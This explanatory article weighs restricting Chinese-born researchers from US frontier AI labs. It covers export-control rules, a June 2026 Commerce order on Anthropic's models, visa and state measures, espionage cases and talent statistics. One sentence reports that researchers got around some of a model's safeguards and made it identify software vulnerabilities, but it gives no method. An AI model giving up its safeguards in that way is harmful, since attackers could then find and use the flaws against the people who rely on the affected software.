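# Should Chinese-born researchers be restricted from US frontier AI labs and research?

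## Who would be restricted, and what US rules already do

Most frontier labs, the private companies that build the most capable AI models, are American. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. China is one of the labs' main sources of researchers, and the US government also regards it as its chief rival in AI. Some American officials and writers want to keep Chinese researchers out of these labs, sensitive research projects or the country because they fear that some will pass secrets to the Chinese government. Others answer that this would drive away the people who built the US lead.

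Both sides tend to use the term "Chinese researchers" without defining it. It can mean people born in China, Chinese citizens, or people who studied in China. A woman who was born in Wuhan, took her first degree in Beijing and later became a US citizen is Chinese by birth and education but not by citizenship, because China does not recognise dual nationality. A man who moved from China to Seattle at age four and took his first degree in the US may still be a Chinese citizen, but a study that classifies researchers by the country of their first degree would count him as American.

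Most proposals target citizens of China, but the best-known talent counts classify researchers by where they earned their first degree. Those counts can't be used directly to estimate the effect of a ban, because some of the people in them became US citizens years ago.

Place of birth decides almost nothing under the main current US rules, though the public argument often implies that it is the test. None of the measures in the table applies to a naturalised US citizen born in China or to a permanent resident (a green-card holder), even one who still travels on a Chinese passport. The main exception is government security clearance, where investigators also consider a citizen's foreign family and ties. A lab that turned away a naturalised American for being born in Shanghai would also have to contend with Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which bars employers from discriminating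 by national origin.

| Measure | What decides | Chinese citizen on a US visa | Born in China, now a Canadian citizen on a US work visa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deemed-export rule | Latest citizenship or permanent residency | Counts as China | Counts as Canada |
| Arms-export rules | Every citizenship held, past or present | Counts as China | Counts as China and Canada |
| Commerce order of June 2026 | Being a foreign person | Covered | Covered |
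| Student-visa measures of 2025 | Chinese citizenship | Covered, if a student | Not covered |
| H-1B fee of 2025 | Being hired from abroad on that visa | Covered, if hired from abroad | Covered, if hired from abroad |
| Florida's SB 846 | Permanent home in a listed country | Covered, if home is still China | Covered only if home is still China |

### The deemed-export rule

Under US law, explaining to a Chinese citizen in San Jose how to build a controlled machine counts as an export, just as shipping the machine to Shanghai does. Lawyers call the explanation a "deemed export." The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security administers the rule as part of its controls on civilian technology with military uses.

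US restrictions on sharing technology with a foreign person start with a release. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.15 Release*, this happens when the person inspects an item in a way that reveals the technology, or receives it through a spoken or written exchange. Showing a design on a shared screen or discussing it over lunch is enough, even if nothing leaves the building. The rule covers technology and source code, the form of a program that people can read and edit, but not object code, the compiled form that a machine runs.

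The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Exports FAQs* exempt green card holders, people who have become US citizens, and protected persons such as refugees and people with asylum. Everyone else, including students, visiting scholars, engineers on work visas, and tourists, is a foreign person.

For a foreign person, the employer must then determine which country the "export" goes to, based on the person's latest citizenship or permanent residency. In an example from the same *Deemed Exports FAQs*, a transfer to an Indian who becomes British counts as a transfer to the United Kingdom. In the mid-2000s, the Commerce Department's own inspector general recommended using country of birth instead, out of concern that people from sensitive countries could gain access without scrutiny by acquiring a second nationality. The bureau rejected the recommendation, according to an account on Mondaq.

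In that case, the employer needs a licence if sending the same technology to that country would require one. Exceptions exist for nationals of partner countries. No comparable exception covers nationals of China, according to *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, a Just Security article published after the events of June 2026.

Suppose two Chinese citizens work as engineers at an American electronics firm, one on a work visa and the other with a green card. Their manager wants to show them design data that would need a licence to be exported to China. She can show the green-card holder at once, but she needs a licence from the Commerce Department before she can show the engineer on the visa. Until it arrives, she has to keep him away from the data, which may mean leaving him out of meetings. If he gets a green card, the requirement disappears, even though his family, loyalties and knowledge haven't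 changed. Neither engineer may email the data to someone in China without authorisation, because that would be an ordinary export.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidelines for Preparing Export License Applications Involving Foreign Persons* (2024) requires a separate application for each person. Each application must include the person's place of birth and a résumé covering education, jobs, publications and military service, with an explanation of any gaps. Birthplace does not determine whether someone needs a licence, but officials see it when they judge the risk that the technology will be diverted. Their stated policy is to approve applications unless that risk is unacceptable, provided the employer accepts conditions such as a yearly report on the person's immigration and job status.

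These rules apply only to technology that the government controls, and until June 2026 it had placed few controls on AI models. A January 2025 rule would have controlled model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, but the Trump administration adopted a policy of not enforcing it. A Chinese citizen could therefore usually work on a frontier model without a licence. However, a model's output may itself be controlled technology. Just Security gives the example of a researcher who tests an unreleased model for dangerous knowledge of chemical or biological weapons. If the model answers well, the lab may have released controlled technology to the researcher.

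Arms-export rules are much harsher. They govern military items and the related technical data, and the policy is to deny licences for Chinese nationals outright. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Prohibited exports, imports, and sales to or from certain countries* (2014) already listed China among the embargoed countries. Boston College's *Key Definitions* explain that releasing technical data to someone counts as an export to every country where that person holds or has ever held citizenship, so a release to a Chinese-born Canadian on a US work visa still counts as an export to China. Just Security expects AI labs to keep Chinese nationals off work designed to draw weapons-related answers out of a model, but sees no need to keep them off the model altogether.

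### The order of June 2026

For a little over two weeks in June 2026, the government went much further. On 9 June, Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public with heavy safeguards, and Claude Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners working on cyber defence. On 12 June, a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, required the company to get a licence, until further notice, before any export of either model, including deemed exports, to any destination or "to any 'foreign person' wherever located" (News Times, 2026).

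Anthropic said in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it switched both models off for every customer because it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. It also cut off its own foreign employees, whom the order also covered. Nearly a week later, many workers still had little idea why, according to NDTV's *"What To Believe?" US Order On AI Models Leaves Anthropic Workers Confused*.

What explanation officials gave had little to do with staff. Amazon researchers had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. According to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), Lutnick wrote that the models might reach military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern. Anthropic replied that weaker models already on the market could find the same flaws. But a Bloomberg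 report carried by Insurance Journal noted that the order coincided with growing concern in Washington about insiders stealing model weights.

Although Lutnick named China, the order applied to a Canadian or a Briton at Anthropic exactly as it applied to a Chinese citizen. Under the letter's wording, it did not cover Chinese-born colleagues with green cards or US passports, because export law defines "foreign person" to exclude them. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) used the slightly less precise phrase "any foreign national", which in everyday English would include green-card holders too.

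Commerce withdrew the controls in two steps. On 26 June, Lutnick dropped the licence requirement for Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), which reported from the letter. Fable 5 stayed restricted until 30 June, when Commerce lifted the controls on both models, and Anthropic reopened it to users worldwide the next day. Anthropic and Just Security both describe the controls as lifted, which fits the public relaunch better than S&P Global's (2026) description of the reversal as partial.

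The order's legality is disputed. The Commerce Department has long sent companies private letters, known as "is informed" letters, telling them that a particular sale needs a licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* describes that power as established but the breadth of this use as unprecedented. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Lutnick relied partly on a provision about military intelligence in specific countries to justify a requirement covering all foreigners. He also treated using a model over the internet as a release of technology, although the Bureau of Industry and Security had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. One of Anthropic's customers, a legal technology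 company with employees in Canada, sued to have the order struck down.

Two Democrats and two Republicans in Congress were also uneasy. In a letter of 18 June, the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), they asked Lutnick what evidence he had and whether other developers should expect the same. At a House hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, said that no other department had needed to sign off on the order. He added that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" (quoted by S&P Global).

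Before the letter, administration officials had reportedly floated barring foreign employees of US labs from frontier models, but industry pushback kept the idea out of the President's 2 June executive order on AI. Just Security relays this from The Information's exclusive *Anthropic Ban Stirs Concerns at OpenAI and Beyond*, which covers fears of a crackdown on foreign AI talent. This is one outlet's reporting of private discussions, and it concerns foreigners in general. If the report is right, officials were considering excluding foreign staff before anyone at Commerce had heard of a flaw in Fable 5, which may be the most telling part of the story for foreign researchers.

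Later interventions have taken a different approach. Semafor reported that the White House asked OpenAI to limit its next model to government-approved users, a restriction based on who the customer is rather than on nationality. In November 2026 the administration issued rules against remote use of advanced American chips and servers, as ABC News reported in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). Those rules cover outside access to computing power and don't restrict who works at American labs.

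### The visa fight

Researchers from China usually reach American labs through American graduate schools, so visa rules can keep them out of those labs even without a hiring ban. One such rule is Proclamation 10043, which President Trump signed in May 2020 and President Biden kept. It bars Chinese citizens from entering for graduate study or research if they have studied or worked at institutions that support China's "military-civil fusion" strategy, Beijing's effort to turn civilian research to military use. It is the only measure discussed here that depends on where in China a person was educated, and it applies only to Chinese citizens, not to everyone born in China.

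On 28 May 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced that his department would "aggressively revoke" the visas of Chinese students, including those with connections to the Communist Party or in "critical fields", and would scrutinize new applicants from China and Hong Kong more closely. He defined neither category. The party has around 100 million members, so "connections" could mean anything from spying to having a relative who belongs to it. In March, Representative Riley Moore, a West Virginia Republican, had introduced the Stop CCP VISAS Act, a bill to end student and exchange visas for Chinese nationals altogether.

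In June 2025, after trade talks with Beijing, President Trump said that Chinese students were welcome, and on 25 August he said that the United States would let in 600,000 of them. About 277,000 were in the country in the 2023–24 academic year, so this sounded like a plan to double the number. The White House explained that he meant two years' worth of visas and no change of policy. Even on that reading, he had publicly contradicted the intent of Rubio's announcement within three months.

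Less than four weeks later, on 19 September 2025, Trump issued a proclamation imposing a $100,000 payment on new petitions for H-1B visas, the main work visa for skilled professionals. The proclamation does not mention China. The immigration service clarified in October that the fee does not apply to people already in the country who switch from another status. This exempts the typical case, a Chinese student who finishes a doctorate at an American university and joins a lab nearby. A lab would have to pay the fee to hire someone directly from Beijing, Bangalore or Paris. Indians receive far more H-1B visas than Chinese citizens do.

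The proclamation was to run for twelve months unless the President extended it. *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026), an October New York Times report carried by The Straits Times, described how the US administration had made it harder for companies to hire foreign researchers, while China was offering scientists a new visa and generous grants.

### Florida and other states

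States have less power over immigration, but they have considerable power over their own universities. Florida's SB 846, which Governor Ron DeSantis signed in May 2023, restricts agreements between public universities or colleges and "foreign principals" from seven countries: China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba, Venezuela and Syria. The term includes any individual who has a permanent home in one of those countries and is neither a US citizen nor a permanent resident. The law covers hiring because a job is an agreement. A university needs approval from the state board that oversees it to hire such a person, for example a doctoral student as a paid laboratory assistant.

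Domicile, meaning a person's permanent home, is a separate test from birth, citizenship and education. For students it comes close to a citizenship test, because federal law grants a student visa only to someone who keeps a residence abroad and does not intend to abandon it. A Chinese doctoral student who truthfully applies for one has more or less declared a Chinese domicile.

Two Chinese doctoral students at Florida International University and a professor at the University of Florida sued in March 2024, arguing that the law discriminated against them and interfered with federal control of immigration. In spring 2025, a federal district judge in Miami granted a preliminary injunction against the hiring restrictions. A preliminary injunction applies only while the case continues and does not settle whether the law is legal.

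Other states have mostly targeted property. Texas's SB 17 of 2025, like Florida's SB 264 of 2023, restricts land purchases by people domiciled in China and several other countries. Like Florida's SB 846, the Texas law exempts citizens and permanent residents. In January 2026, Texas Governor Greg Abbott froze new H-1B petitions at state agencies and public universities for workers of every nationality.

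## The case for keeping Chinese nationals out

The careful version of the argument for exclusion applies even if Chinese researchers are loyal. It starts from the claim that advanced AI will decide which country is the strongest military power. Most of the value of an AI programme lies in a few methods and one file of model weights, so a single insider could give most of it away. The Chinese government can force an honest employee to do this by invoking its intelligence law or threatening relatives in China. The threat may come years after hiring, so no background check can rule it out. Anyone who accepts these claims will conclude that people Beijing can coerce should have no access to the secrets.

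### Why a few secrets might matter so much

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for the military and technical claims in *Situational Awareness*, his June 2024 essay series. In the security chapter, *Lock Down the Labs*, he predicts that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, will be decisive in military competition and that a lead of even a few months could determine who wins. In his worst case, China steals a model that can itself do AI research, runs many copies of it, and catches up at once, and both countries then race so hard that they can't make their systems safe.

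Aschenbrenner thought that model weights would become worth stealing only later, and that GPT-4's would not have helped China much. He worried more about "algorithmic secrets", the methods that get a better model out of the same computing power, which a researcher can take to another lab from memory. He estimated that such methods yield a gain of about half an order of magnitude a year, or roughly threefold, which compounds to tenfold in two years and a hundredfold in four. US chip export controls, by his estimate, raise Chinese labs' computing costs only about threefold.

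The estimate depends on Chinese labs not finding the same methods themselves. Aschenbrenner expected American labs to be years ahead if they could keep their methods secret, which now looks too optimistic. He named reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from trial and error, as one of the breakthroughs to deny China. In January 2025, four months after OpenAI released its first reasoning model, the Chinese company DeepSeek published its own method for using reinforcement learning to train a model to reason. Supporters of restrictions can answer that the idea may have leaked, but nobody has shown that it did.

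Others reject the military framing. *Against Aschenbrenner*, a July 2024 reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that presenting AI as a national contest helps bring about the dangerous race Aschenbrenner describes.

### Pressure on honest employees

Article 7 of China's 2017 National Intelligence Law requires organisations and citizens to support and cooperate with state intelligence work in accordance with the law. Two Republican senators, Tom Cotton of Arkansas and Mike Lee of Utah, read it as requiring any Chinese citizen to help when called upon, according to IANS's *Chinese access to US labs draws Senate scrutiny* (2026). Paul Dabbar, a former under secretary at the Department of Energy, cited China's "National Security Law" when he told a Senate hearing in February 2025 that all Chinese citizens must "hand over all information when directed by the Chinese state", the trade publication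 MeriTalk reported.

The article is vaguer than that, and lawyers disagree about how far it reaches citizens abroad. I doubt the dispute matters much.

 A government that can question someone's parents or detain a brother does not need a statute.

There is good evidence that Beijing uses relatives in this way. In 2023 a federal jury in Brooklyn convicted three men over a scheme in which Chinese officials had a wanted man's elderly father flown to New Jersey to press his son to return to China. The scheme was not meant to obtain technology, and none of the public AI theft cases involves coercion, so its use against American AI researchers remains a conjecture, though a reasonable one.

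The people exposed to coercion also differ from the group a nationality rule would cover. China's intelligence law applies to a Chinese citizen with a green card, whom US export rules treat like an American. Threats against relatives could work on a naturalised American with parents in Chengdu, but would have little effect on a Chinese citizen whose whole family lives in California.

The claim about vetting is harder to answer, because a check before hiring can only examine a person's past. But that limit also applies to people the claim's advocates don't want to exclude, since any employee may later run into debt, take a bribe or face blackmail. Geraldine Richmond, another former Energy under secretary, told the same hearing that budget cuts could make laboratory staff easier for China to recruit, and that she had received an offer herself.

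### What Aschenbrenner asks for

Aschenbrenner asks for strict security measures rather than a ban by nationality. These include "extreme personnel vetting and security clearances", regular integrity tests, constant monitoring and limits on employees' freedom to leave. He also wants secure government-style facilities for research staff, data centres with no connection to outside networks, and strict barriers between teams. He thinks close monitoring would be feasible because only dozens of people at a lab need the details of any one breakthrough. He also thinks only the government could run security at this level.

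Requiring security clearances would exclude most Chinese nationals, since the US government normally grants clearances only to citizens. It would also exclude Canadians and green-card holders, which makes it much broader than a ban on Chinese nationals, and it has a different rationale. A naturalised American born in Shanghai could still qualify.

Aschenbrenner's complaints about existing security are mostly about carelessness. He writes that labs measured themselves against "random tech startups" and that people discussed secrets at San Francisco parties. The chapter's harshest criticism of OpenAI comes from the investor Marc Andreessen, who called security there and at other American labs "swiss cheese". Andreessen said he assumed that China was downloading their research every night, and gave the example of a bribed cleaning crew. In a podcast interview with Dwarkesh Patel that June, Aschenbrenner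 said that he had warned OpenAI's board in a memo about weak protection against foreign theft, that the company's HR staff had called his worry about Chinese espionage racist, and that the memo contributed to his dismissal. OpenAI denied that his security concerns had led to it.

The security gap remained after the essay was published. *Implications of the AI security gap*, a later post on the forum LessWrong, described AI companies as still "a long way from state-proof security". In *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, a co-leader of a task force of about 40 people said the task force aimed to make the highest level of protection available to US labs within three years.

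### What Congress has proposed

The senators who do want a ban by nationality have proposed it for the Department of Energy's 17 national laboratories. On 13 January 2026, Cotton, Lee, James Lankford of Oklahoma and eight other Republicans asked Energy Secretary Chris Wright to bar Chinese nationals from every laboratory's sites, information and technology. They wanted to protect the Genesis Mission, a federal programme that joins the laboratories' supercomputers and data into a platform for AI research.

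*Lankford, Cotton, and Colleagues Urge Department of Energy to Ban Chinese Nationals*, from the Office of Senator James Lankford, includes the senators' letter calling for a ban at the department's laboratories. About 3,200 Chinese nationals, not counting green-card holders, received approval for access in fiscal 2024. This approval is not a security clearance, and much of the laboratories' research is unclassified. The senators argued that the department's counterintelligence office could not vet so many people and that China hides their Communist Party ties. More staff could fix the first problem, though perhaps not the second. The senators also wrote that Chinese nationals "will turn everything they know over to the CCP", but cited no case or figure to support this claim about thousands of people.

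Cotton and Lee wrote to Wright again in June. IANS reported their figures for fiscal 2025: about 1,900 short visits by Chinese nationals, 1,300 long research assignments, 2,100 jobs and more than 5,000 uses of laboratory facilities, some of them remote. One person can make several visits or use a facility many times, so adding these figures doesn't give the number of people involved.

The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party has concentrated on universities. Its September 2025 report *Fox in the Henhouse* counted about 1,400 Pentagon-funded papers with Chinese collaborators over two years, more than half involving institutions tied to China's defence research. These were published papers, so the count measures collaboration, not theft. The committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, sponsored the SAFE Research Act, which would withhold federal research money from scientists who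 work with such institutions.

| Measure | Whom it targets | Where it applies | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence act provision | Citizens of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea | Non-public areas of the nuclear security laboratories | Took effect in April 2025 |
| Senators' letter of January 2026 | Chinese nationals | All 17 national laboratories | A request, which two signers were still pressing in June 2026 |
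| GATE Act | Nationals of adversary countries | Energy Department laboratories | Introduced in March 2025 and still a bill in June 2026 |
| SAFE Research Act | Scientists with certain Chinese research ties, whatever their nationality | Federally funded research, mainly at universities | Passed the House in 2025, but Congress left it out of that year's final defence act |
| Stop CCP VISAS Act | Chinese nationals seeking student or exchange visas | Entry to the United States | Introduced in March 2025 |

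None of these measures would make OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind dismiss anyone. The senators' ban could keep a lab's Chinese employees out of joint projects with a national laboratory, and the visa bill would reduce the supply of future recruits. Of the recent federal actions, only the Commerce order of June 2026 applied directly to a frontier lab. Any bill that this Congress does not pass will lapse when it ends in January 2027.

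### The theft cases

Advocates of exclusion most often cite Linwei Ding, a Chinese national who joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. Between May 2022 and April 2023 he copied text from internal files into the notes application on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal cloud account. Prosecutors counted 1,255 documents and about 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. The trade secrets covered Google's custom AI chips, its networking hardware and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer, but did not include a model's weights.

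While still at Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese start-up and then founded another, Zhisuan. The Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* reports that he told investors he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. In late 2023 he applied to a government talent programme in Shanghai, promising to help China reach international standards in computing power. His lawyer told the jury that Ding never used, transferred or tried to sell the files, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026).

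In January 2026 the jury convicted Ding on seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage. Economic espionage requires an intent to benefit a foreign government or knowledge that the theft will do so. On 20 August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out all seven espionage counts for lack of evidence of that intent or knowledge, as Reuters reported in *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). Ding had finished uploading by April 2023, but the evidence of his plans to work with Chinese state bodies came from that September and October. The judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

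On 1 September, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026). Ding is appealing. In October, the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan and four entities linked to MiraclePlus, a Beijing investment firm (China Money Network, *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets*, 2026). The sanctions law covers those who take part in or benefit from major trade-secret theft, even without the state link that prosecutors failed to prove.

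A ban on Chinese citizens would have kept Ding out of Google. His case is still poor evidence for the coercion argument, because the chance to run a company drew him, and no one has suggested that officials threatened him.

In the case of Xuechen Li, the alleged recipient of stolen secrets was an American company, and no link to the Chinese state has emerged. Elon Musk's company xAI sued Li, a former engineer there, in August 2025, alleging that he had admitted taking secrets about its Grok chatbot to bring to its rival OpenAI. Li's citizenship is unclear from the coverage. xAI also sued OpenAI, which said that Li had never worked there. Judge Rita Lin dismissed that suit for good in June 2026 because xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced Li to disclose anything, according to Reuters' *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). A month later, Apple sued OpenAI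 over trade secrets, as Stanciuc (2026) noted in *OpenAI wants its legal fees from xAI, while Apple comes for OpenAI*.

A ban on Chinese nationals would not have stopped the Saudi citizen accused of planting a recorder at OpenAI. On 30 September 2026, the company's security staff found the device plugged into the back of a television in a conference room that executives used. The FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old OpenAI engineer, on 9 October. Prosecutors charged him with intercepting oral communications, not with espionage, and their complaint names neither a purpose nor a recipient, according to Tucker (2026), in *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of placing recording device*. OpenAI reported no sign that he had taken weights or source code. Forlini (2026), in *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of planting secret recording device*, added that neither the company nor the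 FBI had found evidence of a leak.

Older cases outside AI include proven links to the Chinese state, but nationality doesn't reliably identify the offenders in those cases either. Walter Liew, who received a 15-year sentence in 2014 for selling DuPont's pigment technology to Chinese state-owned companies, was a naturalised US citizen born in Malaysia. Prosecutors pursued one of the buyers, the Pangang Group, until they dropped the case in July 2026, according to Sidley's *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case*.

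### How far the cases support a ban

Three incidents are not enough to calculate a theft rate. Even a long list of Chinese offenders would be little help without the number of Chinese nationals who had similar access and stole nothing, and no public source gives a rate by nationality for AI labs. Detected cases are also a biased sample. Investigators may catch more Chinese employees because they watch them more closely, and may miss the professional spies who matter most if those spies hide better than someone promoting a start-up.

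Hawks reply that the main worry is theft nobody detects. Aschenbrenner thinks Ding got caught only because he did "a bunch of other stupid things", such as prominently launching a start-up in China. A competent agent would have avoided these mistakes. *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that former officials told the House Intelligence Committee in July 2026 that US agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology. The hawks are right that a short list of convictions does not show the labs to be safe. But undetected thieves could equally be hackers, bribed Americans or agents of other governments, so the possibility of undetected theft does not show which group to exclude and is a better argument for watching everyone with access to the secrets.

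A ban would also leave other routes to US AI technology open. Hackers can work from China. In distillation, a company trains its own model on a rival model's answers to large numbers of questions, which requires customer accounts but no insider. The White House has accused China of doing this on an industrial scale, according to The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand*. Smugglers of several nationalities supply chips. The Justice Department's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025) announced charges against two Americans and two Chinese nationals over Nvidia processors.

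This weakens the case less for a lab that has largely closed those routes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a lab has an 80% chance of losing its main secrets to hackers and an independent 20% chance of losing them through a Chinese employee. The combined risk is 84%, and a perfectly effective ban lowers it only to 80%. If the lab first cuts the hacking risk to 10%, the same ban lowers the combined risk from 28% to 10%. A ban therefore adds little security at a lab that hackers can easily enter, and considerably more at one that has already done most of what Aschenbrenner asks. Even then, the gain shrinks if China can recruit someone else in the excluded employee's place.

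## The case for keeping Chinese-born researchers in the United States

If an American lab turns away a Chinese-born researcher, that person will usually continue doing AI research elsewhere, most likely in China. Supporters of openness therefore argue that exclusion deprives the US of a researcher and may give China one. They believe the US leads in AI because it employs so many of the world's best researchers, a large share of whom come from China. They generally accept that theft is a real risk, but they think losing these researchers would be worse.

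ITIF, a technology think tank in Washington, argues in *AI Is Powering the US Economy, But Who's Powering AI?* that the contest for talent is "largely zero-sum" and that China has one researcher fewer for every Chinese-born one the US attracts. By the same logic, each researcher who moves from the US to China narrows the US lead by two. If the US has 100 top researchers and China has 80, ten such moves would leave them tied at 90. If the ten went to Toronto or Singapore instead, the US would still lead by ten. The argument therefore depends heavily on where excluded researchers would go.

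Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) supplied much of the early evidence. It reported in 2019 that more than half of the American AI workforce was born abroad. A 2022 CSET study found that about 90% of Chinese nationals who earned science and engineering doctorates at American universities between 2000 and 2015 still lived in the United States in early 2017. The first figure includes immigrants from all countries and the second includes all science and engineering fields, so neither measures how much AI labs depend on Chinese researchers.

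Helen Toner, CSET's interim executive director, called the prospect of a wider crackdown "a real threat to US companies' edge in AI", as Metz and Tan reported in *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research*. Matt Sheehan, an analyst at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argued in the same article that the benefits of hiring Chinese talent far outweigh the risk of espionage. Sheehan's claim is a judgement, because no reliable figure exists for how much espionage harms the labs.

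ITIF also calls worries about theft legitimate, but wants labs to respond with better security. It proposes a special H-1B category for foreign AI researchers, or an easier route to a green card. To argue that immigrants aren't taking Americans' jobs, it cites a forecast by the consultancy Bain that half of AI-related jobs could be unfilled by 2027. The forecast covers AI jobs of every kind, so it is weak evidence about the much smaller group who can improve a frontier model. Simon (2026), writing for the Quincy Institute, a foreign-policy think tank, argues more broadly that Chinese nationals have sustained graduate programmes in engineering and computer science, staffed university laboratories and helped to start technology firms.

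### Counting the researchers

Most of the numbers in this debate come from the Global AI Talent Tracker, which the think tank MacroPolo published in 2020 and later updated with data for 2022. MacroPolo sampled researchers whose papers were accepted at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and looked up where each had studied and where each worked. NeurIPS accepted 21.6% of submissions in 2019 and 25.6% in 2022, so *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* treats these researchers as roughly the top 20% in AI, or the "top tier".

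Because the tracker assigns nationality by where researchers earned their first degree, it misses some prominent Chinese-born researchers. Fei-Fei Li, the Stanford computer scientist, grew up in Sichuan but earned her first degree at Princeton, so the tracker counts her as American.

MacroPolo has since closed and announced that it would publish no new work. It did not produce the "Version 3.0" that later appeared on its former archive site, although reputable articles have repeated the figures. The real successor is the Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, which Damien Ma and Binyi Yang published in September 2026. They kept MacroPolo's approach but used AI tools to cover more than 10,000 authors from NeurIPS 2025, about 40% of the total, compared with 675 in the 2019 sample.

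| Share of top-tier researchers | 2019 (MacroPolo) | 2022 (MacroPolo) | 2025 (Carnegie Endowment) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took first degree in China | 29% | 47% | 57% |
| Took first degree in the US | 20% | 18% | 13% |
| Work at US institutions | 59% | 42% | 34% |
| Work at Chinese institutions | 11% | 28% | 41% |

The last two columns aren't perfectly comparable. Ma and Yang put the 2022 shares at 46% for the US and 27% for China. These differ slightly from MacroPolo's figures, but the direction of change is the same with either baseline.

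While the American share of the top tier shrank, people of Chinese origin made up a growing share of the top-tier researchers at American institutions. Their share rose from 27% in 2019 to 38% in 2022, just above the 37% who had taken their first degree in the US. Ma and Yang found a further rise of four percentage points by 2025. Among the most elite 2%, whom MacroPolo tracked separately, ITIF's figures imply that 28% were of American origin and 26% of Chinese origin in 2022.

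These figures don't directly count researchers at the frontier labs. NeurIPS authors include professors and doctoral students from across the field, and the labs keep much of their most valuable work unpublished. MacroPolo also based its 2020 count of people at American institutions on where employers were headquartered, so the count would include a researcher at Microsoft's Beijing lab.

The evidence from inside the labs is patchy. When Meta announced its Superintelligence Lab in 2025, it named 11 researchers, all of them immigrants, and Metz and Tan report that seven were born in China. *美媒：全球近六成顶尖AI人才本科出自中国，41%最终留在中国工作* (2026), 凤凰网's Chinese summary of a Washington Post article by Ma, cites The Economist's finding that 15% of the contributors to OpenAI's GPT-5 had at least one degree from a Chinese university, far below 38%. OpenAI may rely less on Chinese talent than universities do,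 or many of its Chinese-born staff may have taken all their degrees in America.

The US has kept its lead in models while its share of these authors fell from 59% to 34%, which complicates the case for openness. Either conference papers are a poor guide to who can build a frontier model, or other advantages, such as America's better access to advanced chips, have made up for the lost share. Talent may still matter a great deal, but the tracker can't show that the US lead depends on it.

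### What expulsion would do

MacroPolo's *America's Got AI Talent* (2020) estimates the effects of excluding Chinese students and researchers from the US, using the 2019 data and assuming that everyone affected would return to the country of their first degree. If the US had cancelled Chinese students' visas, it would have lost 32% of its top-tier AI students, and China would have more than tripled its own. If the US had removed every researcher of Chinese origin, it would have lost 29% of its top-tier researchers, China would have more than doubled its own, and the American lead would have shrunk by two-thirds.

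The same calculation with the 2022 shares gives a worse result for the US. American institutions had 42% of the world's top-tier researchers, and 38% of those were of Chinese origin, or about 16% of the world's top tier. If all of these Chinese-origin researchers moved to Chinese institutions, the American share would fall to 26% and the Chinese share would rise to 44%.

These are upper limits, because they include naturalised Americans, whom the proposals in Congress would not expel, and some of the others would choose Canada or Europe over China. A ban confined to frontier labs would be milder still, because a researcher who couldn't work at OpenAI could take a post at an American university. But it would mainly affect recent graduates, who have the most working years ahead of them, because they are the least likely to have a green card or a US passport.

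### Who stays and who goes home

*Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) revisits the 2019 sample, which included 100 Chinese-origin researchers at American institutions. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had gone to Chinese companies or universities, and three were elsewhere. The US would therefore lose more by excluding Chinese researchers than it would if most were leaving anyway.

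Of the 87, 41 worked for companies, 40 were professors and six were finishing doctorates or in postdoctoral posts. More than half of the company researchers worked at one of seven large firms, including Google, Meta and Nvidia. All 87 stayed through a pandemic, long visa delays and a series of espionage prosecutions, many of which collapsed. That retention is impressive, even for a sample of only 100.

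But these people had already established themselves in America by 2019, so their choices are weak evidence about students who were then still in Beijing or Hefei. More of the younger group are staying in China. In 2019, 34% of top-tier researchers with a Chinese first degree were in China. Ma and Yang put the share at 57% in 2022 and 69% in 2025. They suggest that jobs in China's AI industry have become easier to find and that American visa restrictions have made it harder for graduate students to come. Ma wants the US to repeal the 2020 proclamation that bars some Chinese graduate students, according to 凤凰网.

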